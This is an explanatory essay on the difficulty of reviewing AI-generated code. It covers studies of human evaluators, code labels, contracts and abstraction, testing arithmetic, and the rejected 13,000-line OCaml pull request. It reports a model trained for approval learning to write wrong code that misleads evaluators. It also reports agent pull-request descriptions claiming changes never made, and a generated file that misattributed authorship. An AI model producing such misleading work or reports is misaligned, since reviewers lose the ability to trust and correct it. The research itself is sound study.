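He and colleagues could count reversals and bug fixes at the company they studied, but not the defects that reviewers let through, because nobody had a list of them. In an experiment, researchers can count wrong approvals by asking people to judge programs that the researchers already know to be correct or incorrect.

### Training a model to win approval

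In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people wrongly approved a model's answers before and after it was trained to win human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people's ratings instead of tests, and those ratings can be wrong. Wen and colleagues cite several earlier studies as evidence that people who judge models' answers take shortcuts and overlook subtle errors, including an investigation by Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) of whether people write less secure code with an AI assistant. If raters approve whatever looks right, the training may produce programs that look right but contain errors.

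The programs were solutions to contest problems from a collection called APPS. The problems have an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. The model was a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder, which the team first trained to imitate the solutions included in APPS.

The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to learn a rating from, so they built a substitute reward. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly judged programs by writing simple tests, about 2.4 per program. The reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 if it didn't. It correlated with human evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. Actual correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49.

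Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, then judged programs for 250 problems. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether a program came from the model before or after the training.

After the training, evaluators approved a share of the model's programs that was 14.3 percentage points higher, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators approved 47.9% of the programs, up from 29.6%. The share of all verdicts that were mistaken rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing at random. Nine of the ten evaluators became less accurate. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote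 slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless.

The incorrect programs had changed in ways that made the evaluators' methods less effective. Before the training, an incorrect program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but afterwards it could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. The later programs also had fewer helper functions and more nested loops and conditions. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests, which these programs tended to pass. Evaluators often began by looking for lines that would crash in unusual cases, for example by reading past the end of a list, and the later programs had fewer of these lines.

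For one problem, the earlier program put its main calculation in a separate function called `check`. It passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but the evaluator's first test showed that it was wrong. The later program used tangled nested loops and passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests, but it passed every test the evaluator tried.

Part of this result follows almost directly from the design. Training rewarded programs that passed a couple of simple tests, and the evaluators relied on a few simple tests, so their tests were bound to become less informative. The loss of readability is more surprising, because the reward did not depend on readability. Presumably the model had learned tidy structure from human solutions, and the new training did not reward keeping it.

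A control experiment supports the idea that the flawed reward was to blame. Wen and colleagues retrained the model, rewarding only programs that passed all the tests for a problem. Its programs became more accurate, and its incorrect programs misled evaluators far less often. Evaluators' confidence was also better calibrated. Wrong programs therefore become harder to spot because training rewards the same superficial signs of correctness that reviewers look for, not because of reinforcement learning itself.

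The stand-in reward is the weakest part of the programming experiment, because training used no human ratings. But the team ran a parallel experiment on reading comprehension with two rewards learned from human judgements. Wrong approvals rose there too, from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other.

The 47.9% figure comes from ten students judging a small, long-outdated model's solutions to contest problems unrelated to their own work, so it doesn't estimate how often professionals approve faulty pull requests. The statistical evidence that individual evaluators became less accurate is also borderline (*p* = 0.049). The experiment is better evidence for the mechanism, which doesn't depend on the size of the model.

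### Missing what is wrong

Later work found a similar weakness when the model had no special training. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) had 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, judge assertions rather than whole programs. An assertion, like the last line of the test for the refund program, states something that must be true of a function's result. Some researchers have proposed that people review model-written assertions instead of the code, because there is less to read.

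Each participant saw ten short functions, each with an assertion written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and decided whether the assertion fitted the function. They recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they had judged it correctly.

These rates make it possible to work out how much an approval is worth:

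odds of being correct after approval = odds before × (share of correct items approved) / (share of incorrect items approved)

The last factor is 73.9 / 51.0, or about 1.45. If 10 of every 100 assertions are wrong before review, approval raises the odds that an assertion is correct from 9 to 1 to about 13 to 1, and about 7 of every 100 approved assertions are still wrong.

The widest gap was for a function that returns the items two lists have in common, in order and without duplicates. The incorrect assertion computed the expected answer from the first list without removing duplicates. For the lists `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, it required `[1, 1]`, while the function correctly returns `[1]`. Only 10% of those who saw this assertion noticed that it was wrong, whereas 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it.

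To find out how people reached such verdicts, the researchers asked ten more programmers to think aloud. The programmers often compared the assertion with the function's documentation clause by clause. This works well for spotting a missing requirement, such as a check that all the inputs are whole numbers, but badly when a clause mentions all the right things and computes the wrong result, as in the example with duplicates. In the main experiment, participants who caught an incorrect assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, while those who accepted it spent 97.

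Some assertions came with a comment in English, but participants did no better with an accurate comment than with none. When a comment left out part of what the assertion checked, they were right 54.3% of the time, compared with 62.7% without a comment. That difference could be due to chance, but accuracy was significantly lower with incomplete comments than with complete ones. Participants were also more confident with incomplete comments than with none. This matters for the shop's manager, who may have only the model's description to go on.

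A more detailed request may help a reviewer more than an explanation written afterwards. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* reports that developers overtrusted generated code when the request left constraints unstated. They became too cautious when the specification listed every constraint, forbidden behaviour and unusual case, even though the code was better. Unstated requirements are harder to check than listed ones because the reviewer has to think of them first.

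Kaufman and colleagues designed their experiment to study comments. They noticed the gap between correct and incorrect assertions only when they began to analyse the results, so that comparison is exploratory. They also used no assertions written by people, so we don't know whether similar mistakes by people would have been easier to catch.

### What a label changes

If reviewers overlook faults because they trust the source too much, they might be more careful when told that a model wrote the code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code before October 2021, but in two of the files, labels attributed some passages to an invented tool, CodeForgeAI, and gave the request that had supposedly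 produced them. Each passage was labelled for only some participants, so any difference came from the label alone.

The label made people look at the code longer. For one 25-line passage, it added about 15 seconds, or 60%, to the time their eyes rested on the code, but it made little difference for the shortest passages. The researchers also measured how far the eyes jumped between resting points, on the theory that shorter jumps mean closer reading. The label didn't change this distance, so the researchers conclude that the reviews took longer without becoming more thorough.

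That conclusion depends heavily on the length of the jumps. Someone who reads a passage twice at the same pace makes jumps of the same length, and the second reading may well reveal something new. Khojah and colleagues themselves cite Chandrika and others, who found that people who looked longer at faulty code also found more of its faults. The team had planted faults in all four files, so the study could have settled the question, but they told participants that they wouldn't assess performance and didn't measure how many faults anyone found. Extra time doesn't guarantee better verdicts, as Wen's evaluators showed.

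Labels saying who wrote a piece of code can also change which code people prefer. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, showed 79 master's students and 14 professionals two fixes for each of four real security flaws. GPT-4o had written one fix and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the other. After participants picked a fix, the researchers told them, falsely, that a person had written one of the two, and let them choose again. Participants switched in 17.2% of cases when their first choice supposedly came from a model, and in 6.5% when it supposedly came from a person.

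The students accounted for the whole difference. The professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases under either label, but with so few cases the study could easily have missed a real effect. Most participants kept their choice regardless of the label. Both fixes for each flaw had passed the relevant tests, so the study measured preferences, not skill at finding faults.

Other labels seem to work similarly. In *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), 37 students reviewed Java fixes labelled as high or low priority and as the work of a senior or a junior developer. The priority label affected how long they took and how highly they rated the code, and the developer's stated seniority affected where they looked. Neither affected whether they accepted the fix. There is therefore fairly good evidence that labels change how people read code, but none of these experiments shows that labels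 help them catch more faults.

### Learning from writing

A programmer who writes a function by hand also learns how it works. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured how much of this knowledge is lost when a model writes the code. Their 35 participants, a mix of students, academics and professional developers, each wrote one short Java function by hand and another with a chatbot's help. For a third function, they read only the description. The researchers then planted four or five faults in each function, such as a plus changed to a minus, and asked participants to find them, without having told them about this task in advance.

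| Code | Faults found | Estimated time per fault | Markings that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds | 2.4% |
| Produced with the chatbot | 80.0% | 41.6 seconds | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds | 12.7% |

People were much better at finding faults in code they had produced with a chatbot than in code they had never seen, but somewhat worse than at finding faults in code they had written themselves. Memory accounts for a good part of these differences. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59.3% of the faults they found in their own functions, compared with 34.3% for the chatbot's. People who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task did significantly worse.

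The experiment probably overstates how well both groups that had produced the code would find faults in practice. The researchers planted faults only in functions that had passed their tests, so these participants could compare the faulty version with a working one they remembered. When a model's code is wrong from the start, there is no correct version to remember. The functions were also short, and the chatbot ran Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model. Someone whose coding agent writes thousands of lines may perform more like the group in the third row of the table than the group in the second.

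A colleague who reviews a pull request has usually not seen the code before, whether a person or a model wrote it. The difference is that when a person writes the code, at least one member of the team knows it as well as the participants knew their own functions, and can answer the reviewer's questions.

Relying on a model may also slow the learning of skills that reviewers need. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 52 developers completed two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. All of them then took a quiz on the library without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which the paper reports as a 17% difference, and did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

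The gap was largest on questions about debugging and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin suggest this is because both groups read a similar amount of code, but the group without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. They hadn't planned to compare question types, so this result is weaker evidence than the overall one. Both did the research at Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant, so the finding runs against the company's commercial interest.

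How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. The four who only had it write the code averaged 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65% and took just two and a half minutes longer. Two people who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. As *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out, these groups are small, and Shen and Tamkin report no formal test of the differences between them. Developers also chose their own way of working, and those who asked good questions may have been better at learning to begin with. The experiment measured how well people learned something new in about an hour, so it can't show whether experienced reviewers gradually lose skills they already have.

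### Does reviewing take more understanding than writing?

The software engineer Diomidis Spinellis offers a general explanation for these difficulties in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026). He argues that programmers need to understand a system better when they work with AI than without it. Someone who writes a substantial change by hand has to understand the existing code or the change won't work, which Spinellis calls a built-in control gate. But someone who reviews a generated change that has already passed its tests can approve it without understanding it, and nothing will reveal the mistake.

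Oertel's results fit the idea that writing builds understanding, but they don't show that reviewing requires more understanding. Reviewers could approve a colleague's change without understanding it long before language models existed. This matters now mainly because a generated change may have no author who had to understand it either.

Without the gate, reviewers have to judge for themselves whether they understand the code, and Spinellis doubts that they can. He cites psychological research in which people overestimated how well they understood everyday devices such as sewing machines and can openers. Similarly, Kaufman's programmers were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. More encouragingly, Oertel and colleagues found that participants who rated their understanding of a function one point higher on a five-point scale needed about 20% less time per fault. The two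 results are compatible, because people may have a fair sense of how well they know code they helped to produce and still have little idea whether a particular verdict on unfamiliar code is right.

Spinellis also expects junior programmers to be at greater risk, because people with less skill tend to overestimate themselves more. The evidence for this is thin so far. Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that experience with programming, Python, assertions or language models predicted accuracy. In Oertel's sample, people who rated themselves as better programmers found faults faster, but those with more years of professional experience were slightly slower. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of professional practice, likewise concludes that seniority doesn't reliably make people good at working with AI.

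He also argues that models produce faults that look plausible, because they generate the most probable next tokens. People, by contrast, make mistakes for many reasons, such as a lapse of attention or a misread requirement, and a reviewer who thinks differently will often notice. Wen's experiment supports the worry that models' faults are hard to notice, but not this explanation. When the model had learned only to predict text, its faults were comparatively easy to find. They became harder to find after reinforcement learning rewarded it for programs that pass simple tests. Settling the question would take an experiment in which reviewers look for faults in similar programs, some made by people and some by a current model, without knowing which is which.

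Finally, Spinellis points to *automation bias*, the tendency to trust automated systems too much and check them too little. The labelling experiments give this little support. Participants spent more time on code that they believed a model had written, and students were more likely to abandon it. But the label drew attention to the code's origin, and the participants knew that researchers were watching. Automation bias may be more of a danger in everyday work, where a reviewer may see dozens of generated changes a week that pass all their tests. Oertel's interviews suggest that it is. Ten participants admitted that they had checked the chatbot's code only superficially, and one described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done".

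## Why expanded programs are hard to check, and how abstraction helps

A reviewer who wants to do more than run the tests has to read the program. How long that takes depends on both what the program does and how much of its text repeats.

An *expanded program* contains the full code in every place where a short call could have stood. A *compiler*, which translates source code into instructions for a processor, often expands a program by copying a function's body into the places that call it. This copying, called *inlining*, saves the processor the little work of making each call. A *macro* is a short expression that a tool replaces with longer code before the program runs. Programs also contain *boilerplate*, near-identical code that they need in many places, such as the lines that open a file, check for errors and close it.

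People rarely see the expanded code that inlining and macros produce, because they read the short version. But a language model can write expanded code directly into a pull request, where someone has to review it. Wen and colleagues saw a version of this in a model trained to win approval, whose programs had fewer helper functions after the training. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that generated contributions flagged by open-source maintainers as low in quality mostly add code. That is consistent with a habit of writing new code instead of reusing what exists, though most new features add code too.

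### Eleven functions or 1,024 copies

In the following program, every function except the last calls the next one twice:

```python
def f1(x):
    return f2(f2(x))

def f2(x):
    return f3(f3(x))

# f3 to f10 follow the same pattern

def f11(x):
    return x + 1
```

The last function, `f11`, adds 1 to a number. `f10` applies it twice and so adds 2, `f9` adds 4, and the amount keeps doubling until `f1`, which adds 1,024. The program needs eleven two-line definitions.

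To expand it, replace each call with the code it stands for. `f1` calls `f2` twice, so after the first replacement it calls `f3` four times, and after the second it calls `f4` eight times. By the end, the body of `f11` appears 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times:

```python
def f1(x):
    x = x + 1
    x = x + 1
    # 1,022 more lines like these
    return x
```

At 400 lines an hour, the short version takes about three minutes to read and the expanded version takes more than two and a half hours. Adding a twelfth function would add two lines to the short version and double the length of the expanded one.

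The short version defines `f11` once, so every use of it is guaranteed to be the same. The expanded version is longer, and it also has no such guarantee, so a reader has to look to be sure that line 700 matches line 699. If line 700 were `x = x + 2`, the function would add 1,025, and the only sign would be one character in a thousand lines. A simple search would find the odd line here, because the other copies are identical. But copies in real programs usually differ a little, such as in a variable name or an extra check, which makes it hard to tell a deliberate difference from a mistake.

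The advantage of expansion is that everything is in view, so reviewers don't have to open another file to find out what `f2` does. A short helper function that the program uses only once may well be easier to read when its code is written out in place.

### Checking each definition once

Function calls make a program shorter, but they don't by themselves make it quicker to understand. Someone who followed every call in the eleven-function program, as the computer does, would read 2,047 function bodies. A reader can avoid this by relying on each function's *contract*, a statement of what the function requires of its inputs and guarantees about its results. For example, the contract of `f6` is that it takes a whole number and returns that number plus 32. In general, the function numbered *k* is guaranteed to add 2¹¹⁻ᵏ.

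To check `f5`, a reader needs only the contract of `f6`. If `f6` adds 32, then `f5`, which calls it twice, adds 64, as it should. The reader checks separately, and only once, that `f6` adds 32, using the contract of `f7`. The last function calls nothing, so the reader checks its body directly. Eleven such checks establish what `f1` does, and none requires keeping more than two functions in mind.

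A contract also includes requirements for the caller. The refund program halts if a row has no refund mark, so its contract requires every row to have one. A programmer who makes sure of that can use the averages without reading the fourteen lines that compute them. If someone later rewrites those lines, the new lines need checking, but the callers need checking only if the contract changes too.

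Few programmers write contracts out in full. Usually a function's name and docstring have to serve. (Some tools can check contracts written in logic by machine.)

### Where contracts fail

Suppose `f6` actually adds 33. The checks on `f1` to `f5` still succeed, because each relies on a contract, but `f1` now adds 1,056. Its full expansion contains `f6` 32 times, so an error of 1 becomes an error of 32. Anyone who reads `f6` will find the mistake, but if `f6` belongs to a library or an old part of the codebase, outside the pull request, the reviewer is likely to see only its name.

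A contract can also be true and leave out something important. Here is a helper function that the refund program might use:

```python
def remove_refunds(orders):
    """Return the orders that are not refunds."""
    for order in list(orders):
        if order["is_refund"]:
            orders.remove(order)
    return orders
```

The docstring is accurate and the averages are correct, but the function deletes the refunds from the list it was given instead of building a new list. Programmers call such a change a *side effect*. If the shop's software next adds up the month's refunds from the same list, the total is zero. The contract should have required the function to leave the original list unchanged, and a reader who trusts the docstring has no reason to suspect the deletion. The deletion would at least be visible in an expanded version.

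Some faults appear only when correct pieces run together. For example, a function might check whether an item is in stock, subtract one from the stock and confirm the sale. It is correct when run on its own, but if two customers buy the last item at the same moment, both runs may check the stock before either subtracts, and the shop sells the item twice. A reviewer who checks only this function against the contract "sells an item if one is in stock" will miss the fault unless they consider what else might be happening while it runs.

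Contracts about results also don't cover running time, and the number of calls is hard to see in the short version. If `f11` had to fetch its answer from another computer and each fetch took a second, `f1` would take 17 minutes, even though every function still met its contract.

### Why nobody reads compiler output

Programmers already accept enormous amounts of expanded code that no one has read, because compilers produce it. Some people expect programmers to accept code from language models in the same way. They argue that programmers once resisted languages such as C because they gave less control than assembly, a notation close to the processor's own instructions, but eventually accepted them and will accept generated code too. An engineer at the security company Trail of Bits repeatedly heard this argument at a conference of AI engineers and answered it in *Can chatbots craft correct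 code?*, published by the company in December 2025.

Trail of Bits replies that a compiler has to preserve what a program means. It can inline a function or rearrange a loop, but if the output does something the source code doesn't allow, the compiler has a bug. Programmers can therefore check their source code and rely on the compiler's contract, just as the reader of `f5` relies on `f6`. CompCert, a C compiler, has a machine-checked proof that most of its translation steps preserve the program's defined behaviour. Most compilers have no such proof, but a popular compiler translates so many programs that somebody is likely to run into any serious fault, whereas a model's program for a new request may have a single user.

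Trail of Bits also emphasizes determinism, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Models often write different code for the same request, but this seems to be the less important difference from compilers. A deterministic model could still give the same wrong program every time, and a compiler that chose at random among correct translations would still deserve trust. The trouble is that an English request like "leaving out refunds" doesn't define an exact behaviour to preserve, and even when the request is clear, nothing guarantees that the model will follow it.

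A program's meaning can also change when a model translates code into code, with no English to misread. The engineer gave three leading models of the time a C function that adds 1 to a whole number and asked for it in Python. All three wrote the obvious translation. However, a whole number in C has a largest value, commonly 2,147,483,647, and C doesn't define what happens when a program adds 1 to that, while Python returns the next number. Trail of Bits counts this as a change of meaning that all three models missed.

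The translation meets the standard that applies to compilers, since it matches the C function wherever C defines the result. It would be wrong only if code elsewhere depended on what one compiler does at the limit, and nobody could tell that from the function alone, so the example is better evidence that models lack context than that they translate badly.

A compiler can also remove a property that programmers need if that property isn't part of the behaviour it is designed to preserve. Suppose a program compares a password letter by letter and stops at the first mismatch. It takes slightly longer the more letters are right, so an attacker who can time it precisely can work out the password piece by piece. Cryptographers therefore write code that takes the same time for every input. Most languages have no way to state that requirement, and a compiler may break it while making the code faster.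 According to Trail of Bits, developers long had to write the sensitive parts in assembly, which is risky. The company has since built extensions to LLVM, a toolkit that many compilers share, to let compilers preserve constant timing.

A case from the company's own work shows what can go wrong without this guarantee. Its tool Vendetect, which looks for code copied from one project to another, crashed for a user, who asked Claude for help. Claude blamed a function that calls itself, which in Python can use up the available memory if it goes too deep. It then submitted a detailed report and a large pull request that replaced the function with a loop.

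The engineer who had written the function months earlier found Claude's explanation plausible, and the change stopped the crash. But Vendetect also stopped producing output, and its tests failed. The structure of the input data meant that the original function could never go more than a few levels deep. The crash actually came from two file names that differed only in capitalization, which the user's computer couldn't distinguish. The function depended on an unwritten assumption about its inputs, which Claude either missed or didn't rely on. This is one anecdote about a model from 2025 or earlier, but a better model would also have had to discover something that wasn't written in the function.

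### Outlines and smaller pieces

If someone has to read the model's code, a guide to it might help. Asked to explain some code, chatbots tend to write long paragraphs, often more text than the code itself. Shi, Altınbüken and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Outlines for Code*, propose something shorter. An outline divides a function into sections and gives each one a brief statement in English. For the refund program, it could have two statements:

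- Total and count each customer's orders, skipping refunds.
- Divide each total by its count.

The first statement covers lines 3 to 10 and the second covers lines 11 to 14. A docstring usually gives a function's contract, while an outline explains how the function works, which a reviewer or maintainer needs to know. Each statement can appear as a comment directly above the lines it covers, so the reader can move between the outline and the code. For a function that plans a tour through a set of points, the outline was about half as long as the code.

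Shi and colleagues at Google asked professional developers to rate model-generated outlines of real code. The developers rated 60% of them excellent and 90% acceptable or better. In a trial on detecting malicious phone apps, 26 of 30 professional reverse engineers, who work out what a program does without help from its makers, called the outlines very or extremely helpful. Raters judged 83.8% of the generated outlines completely correct and found some fault in the rest.

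These numbers are encouraging, but people can find an outline helpful and still miss the bug. Incomplete comments made the programmers in Kaufman's study more confident but no more accurate, and outlines are deliberately incomplete. The description "Total and count each customer's orders, skipping refunds" would probably stay the same if line 6 contained a stray `not`.

Outlines may be more useful before the code is written. Shi and colleagues suggest that a model could propose an outline first and write the program only after the user approves it. The user could then correct a wrong step before the model writes, and a reviewer reads, the code that depends on it. They also built a prototype in which a programmer edits either the outline or the code and a model updates the other. A reviewer could then read the difference between the old and new outlines as a summary of the change. Shi and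 colleagues still encourage careful review of the model's code, and they treat the code as the source of truth because English is ambiguous.

Dividing a program into pieces doesn't guarantee that the pieces are easy to check. Splitting it every twenty lines, for example, probably wouldn't help much. *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024), which Wen worked on before the experiment on approval, trains a model to split solutions to contest problems. It chooses splits by their "assistive value", meaning whether people manage to repair the divided program and how fast. The training data came from people's repair attempts. In 177 hours of trials, the method let non-experts solve 33.3% more problems and work 3.3 times as fast, matching unassisted experts.

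This is stronger evidence than ratings because it measures what people could do with the pieces. But it is evidence about repair, and people who set out to fix a program expect to find something wrong, while a reviewer of a pull request mostly sees code that is right or nearly so. The contest problems are also self-contained, so they hardly test the hard part of reading a large codebase, which is knowing what the rest of the code relies on.

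At work, reviewers most often see a large change summarized in its pull request description, and agents now write many of these. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found that such descriptions can understate how much a change covers or describe changes the agent never made. Only 1.7% of the pull requests had descriptions that were highly inconsistent with the code, but those took 3.5 times as long to merge. The paper suggests quick checks for reviewers, such as whether the change is empty or the description looks too short for the amount of code.

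Putting the review queue in a better order can also help. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) used 33,707 pull requests by agents to predict which ones would need a lot of reviewers' time, from simple clues such as the size of the change and the types of file. Given one pull request that took a lot of effort and one that didn't, its predictor ranks them correctly 96% of the time. The top 20% of its ranking contains 69% of the high-effort pull requests. The ranking could help a team decide what to send back before anyone starts reading, but it doesn't measure whether the low-effort pull requests are correct.

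If the same model wrote both the code and these aids, the aids are not independent evidence that the program works. A model that misunderstood the request will probably either describe its misunderstanding accurately or describe what it meant to do but failed to do. Claude's report on Vendetect was detailed but wrong about the cause. A reviewer can still learn a lot from an outline by checking each statement against the lines below it and comparing the whole outline with the original request.

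### A 13,000-line change to OCaml

In November 2025, Joel Reymont, a programmer who isn't a compiler specialist, submitted a change of more than 13,000 lines to the open-source compiler for the programming language OCaml. Compilers translate so freely that their output is hard to connect with the source. Reymont's change made the compiler record which source line and variable each part of the output came from, in a standard format called DWARF, so that programmers could step through a running program and inspect it.

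Reymont described the work in an OCaml forum thread, *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote most of the code, ChatGPT 5 reviewed it, and OpenAI's Codex wrote about the last tenth when Claude kept getting stuck. Reymont directed the models for several days without writing any code himself, and reported that all the tests passed and that he could follow and explain the implementation.

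In an earlier forum thread, *Artisanal Coding Is Dead, Long Live Artisanal Coding!*, he had called the coming change "massive" but "fun to review". One member warned that it would affect many layers of the compiler and suggested presenting the design to people who knew those layers before going further. Another pointed out that a team was already building DWARF support in OxCaml, a variant of OCaml, and planned to bring it into the main compiler. That member invited him to help.

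Gabriel Scherer, one of OCaml's maintainers, closed the pull request. According to 21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request*, he objected that nobody had discussed the design beforehand, that the project had too few reviewers for a change of this size, and that the maintainers would have to look after the code for years. He also cited the parallel work in OxCaml and the legal problem that some generated files named an OxCaml contributor, Mark Shinwell, as their author. Reymont said the AI had chosen the attribution and he hadn't questioned it.

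At 400 lines an hour, reading the change once would take more than 32 hours, and few people could have done it properly. Years earlier, a maintainer wrote in the announcement *Maintenance bottlenecks in the compiler distribution* that about five people did the vast majority of the maintenance, with 246 pull requests open, and that most parts of the compiler were within the expertise of only a very few people. Contracts are little help to reviewers who don't know what the rest of the compiler relies on.

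A model's account of its own work can do little to settle a dispute over copying. In Reymont's thread, someone with a similar project wrote that the change looked largely like a copy of OxCaml's, with the same features missing. Reymont replied that he had asked an AI to analyse the attribution, and it had reported substantial differences. The AI may have been right, but the maintainers would have had to compare the code themselves to know.

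Reymont's position was understandable, since he needed a debugger and the models gave him one that worked. He found that projects wanted thorough discussion before seeing any code, which he considered incompatible with the most efficient way of using AI. He quoted a comment from the pull request in which a participant on OCaml's side agreed that the two processes were nearly incompatible, but didn't call either one wrong. The participant blamed some of the uncertainty on the project's lack of a clear AI policy.

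Such a policy has to deal with a change in how much effort it takes to make a contribution. *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, a proposal for the LLVM project, uses the writer Nadia Eghbal's term "extractive" for a contribution that takes more effort to review and merge than it is worth to the project. A change that is too unwieldy to review can be extractive even if its code is correct. Reviewing also takes effort after the first reading. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for code written by people.

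Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain the data-processing project Apache DataFusion, used to think that the effort of opening a pull request earned its author a proper review. By mid-October 2026, the project had 500 open pull requests, up from about 300 in the summer, and one account had submitted twelve in under three hours. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) explains that the maintainers now try to match their effort to the author's. He still sees plenty of generated code that is correct but solves the wrong problem, or a problem nobody has. A reviewer who doesn't know the project could read an accurate outline of such code and see nothing wrong with it.

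OCaml has since adopted its own rules, which a maintainer quotes in *Rejecting AI-generated code*. They exclude plagiarised work and "low-effort productions of code that contributors do not understand". The maintainer doesn't want to ban AI tools, and would rather judge the quality of the result and have contributors disclose the tools they used. Reymont disclosed his and said he understood the code, so the rule on understanding might not have excluded his change. The maintainers would still have had to read 13,000 lines and discuss the design after the code was written.

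## What tests can and cannot show

Reymont argued for his change to OCaml partly by pointing out that all the tests passed. Tests are attractive when there is too much code to read, because a computer can run thousands of them on a program of any length. They can also find faults that readers miss. A reader could overlook a wrong digit in line 700 of the expanded program, but running the program on the number 0 would reveal the mistake by giving 1,025 instead of 1,024. The value of a passing test depends on which inputs it uses and where the right answers come from.

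### Four kinds of test

The test of the refund program in the first section is an *example test*. Such tests are easy to read, but each covers only one input, and programmers tend to pick inputs they had in mind when they wrote the program.

A *property-based test* covers many inputs without anyone working out the answers. The programmer states a rule that must hold for every input, and a tool generates random inputs in search of one that breaks it. For example, deleting the refund rows from a list shouldn't change the averages:

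```python
def test_refund_rows_do_not_matter():
    for _ in range(1000):
        orders = random_orders()
        sales = [row for row in orders if not row["is_refund"]]
        assert average_order_value(orders) == average_order_value(sales)
```

`random_orders` stands for a helper function that generates a list of sales, and `sales` is the same list without its refund rows. The version of the program with a stray `not` fails on the first list that contains a refund, because it averages the refunds in `orders` and has nothing to average in `sales`. But a program that returned totals instead of averages would pass. A second test, checking that each average lies between the customer's smallest and largest order, would catch the totals, but a program that returned each customer's median order would pass both tests.

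A *differential test* runs two programs on the same inputs and compares the results. The shop might have an old, slow program that produces the same report and that the manager has trusted for years. If its results differ from the new program's, at least one of the programs is wrong, though the test doesn't show which. SONAR's comparison of original and rebuilt functions is a test of this kind. Differential tests suit rewrites and translations, where the old program defines the right behaviour.

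*Mutation testing* checks the tests instead of the program. A tool makes a small change to the program, producing a *mutant*, and runs the tests on it. If they still pass, they couldn't have caught that mistake. Here are four mutants of the refund program and their results on the four-row test, where the right answer is 50 for Ana and 25 for Ben:

| Change | Result | Does the test catch it? |
|---|---|---|
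| Line 6: add `not` | Ana −60, Ben missing | Yes |
| Line 7: `break` (leave the loop) instead of `continue` | Ana 50, Ben missing | Yes |
| Line 10: add 2 instead of 1 | Ana 25, Ben 12.5 | Yes |
| Line 13: `//` (divide and round down) instead of `/` | Ana 50, Ben 25 | No |

The last mutant survives because the amounts in the test happen to divide evenly. Adding a customer with orders of 10 and 15 would catch it, since the average is 12.5 and the mutant returns 12. Mutation testing is much less useful for finding a missing requirement, because every mutant is a small variation on existing code. No such variation would turn the refund program into one that matches refunds to orders.

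### The arithmetic of passing tests

Suppose a program gives a wrong answer for a share *p* of inputs, and a tool tests it on *n* inputs drawn independently at random. The probability that every test passes is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one input in 1,000 triggers a fault, 1,000 random tests have about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 tests.

The same formula gives a limit on how faulty a program could be after *n* tests without a failure. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05. The right-hand side is about −3, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so:

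*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 1,000 passing tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, the tests would have had less than a 5% chance of all passing. Richter and Papadakis used the same reasoning to arrive at 59 matching programs. A failure rate of 0.3% may still be too high, because a program that handles a million payments a day would get 3,000 of them wrong.

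The bound also holds only if the test inputs follow the same distribution as the inputs in use. Suppose the manager wants refunded orders ignored, and a differential test compares the refund program with one that does this correctly. Each test list has one order and one refund for the same customer, with amounts picked independently from 1 to 10,000. The programs disagree only when the two amounts match, which happens in one list out of 10,000, so 1,000 tests have about a 90% chance of all passing. In the shop's real data, most refunds probably match an order exactly, so the program would be wrong for most customers who returned something. The bound is even less relevant when an attacker is looking for inputs that fail.

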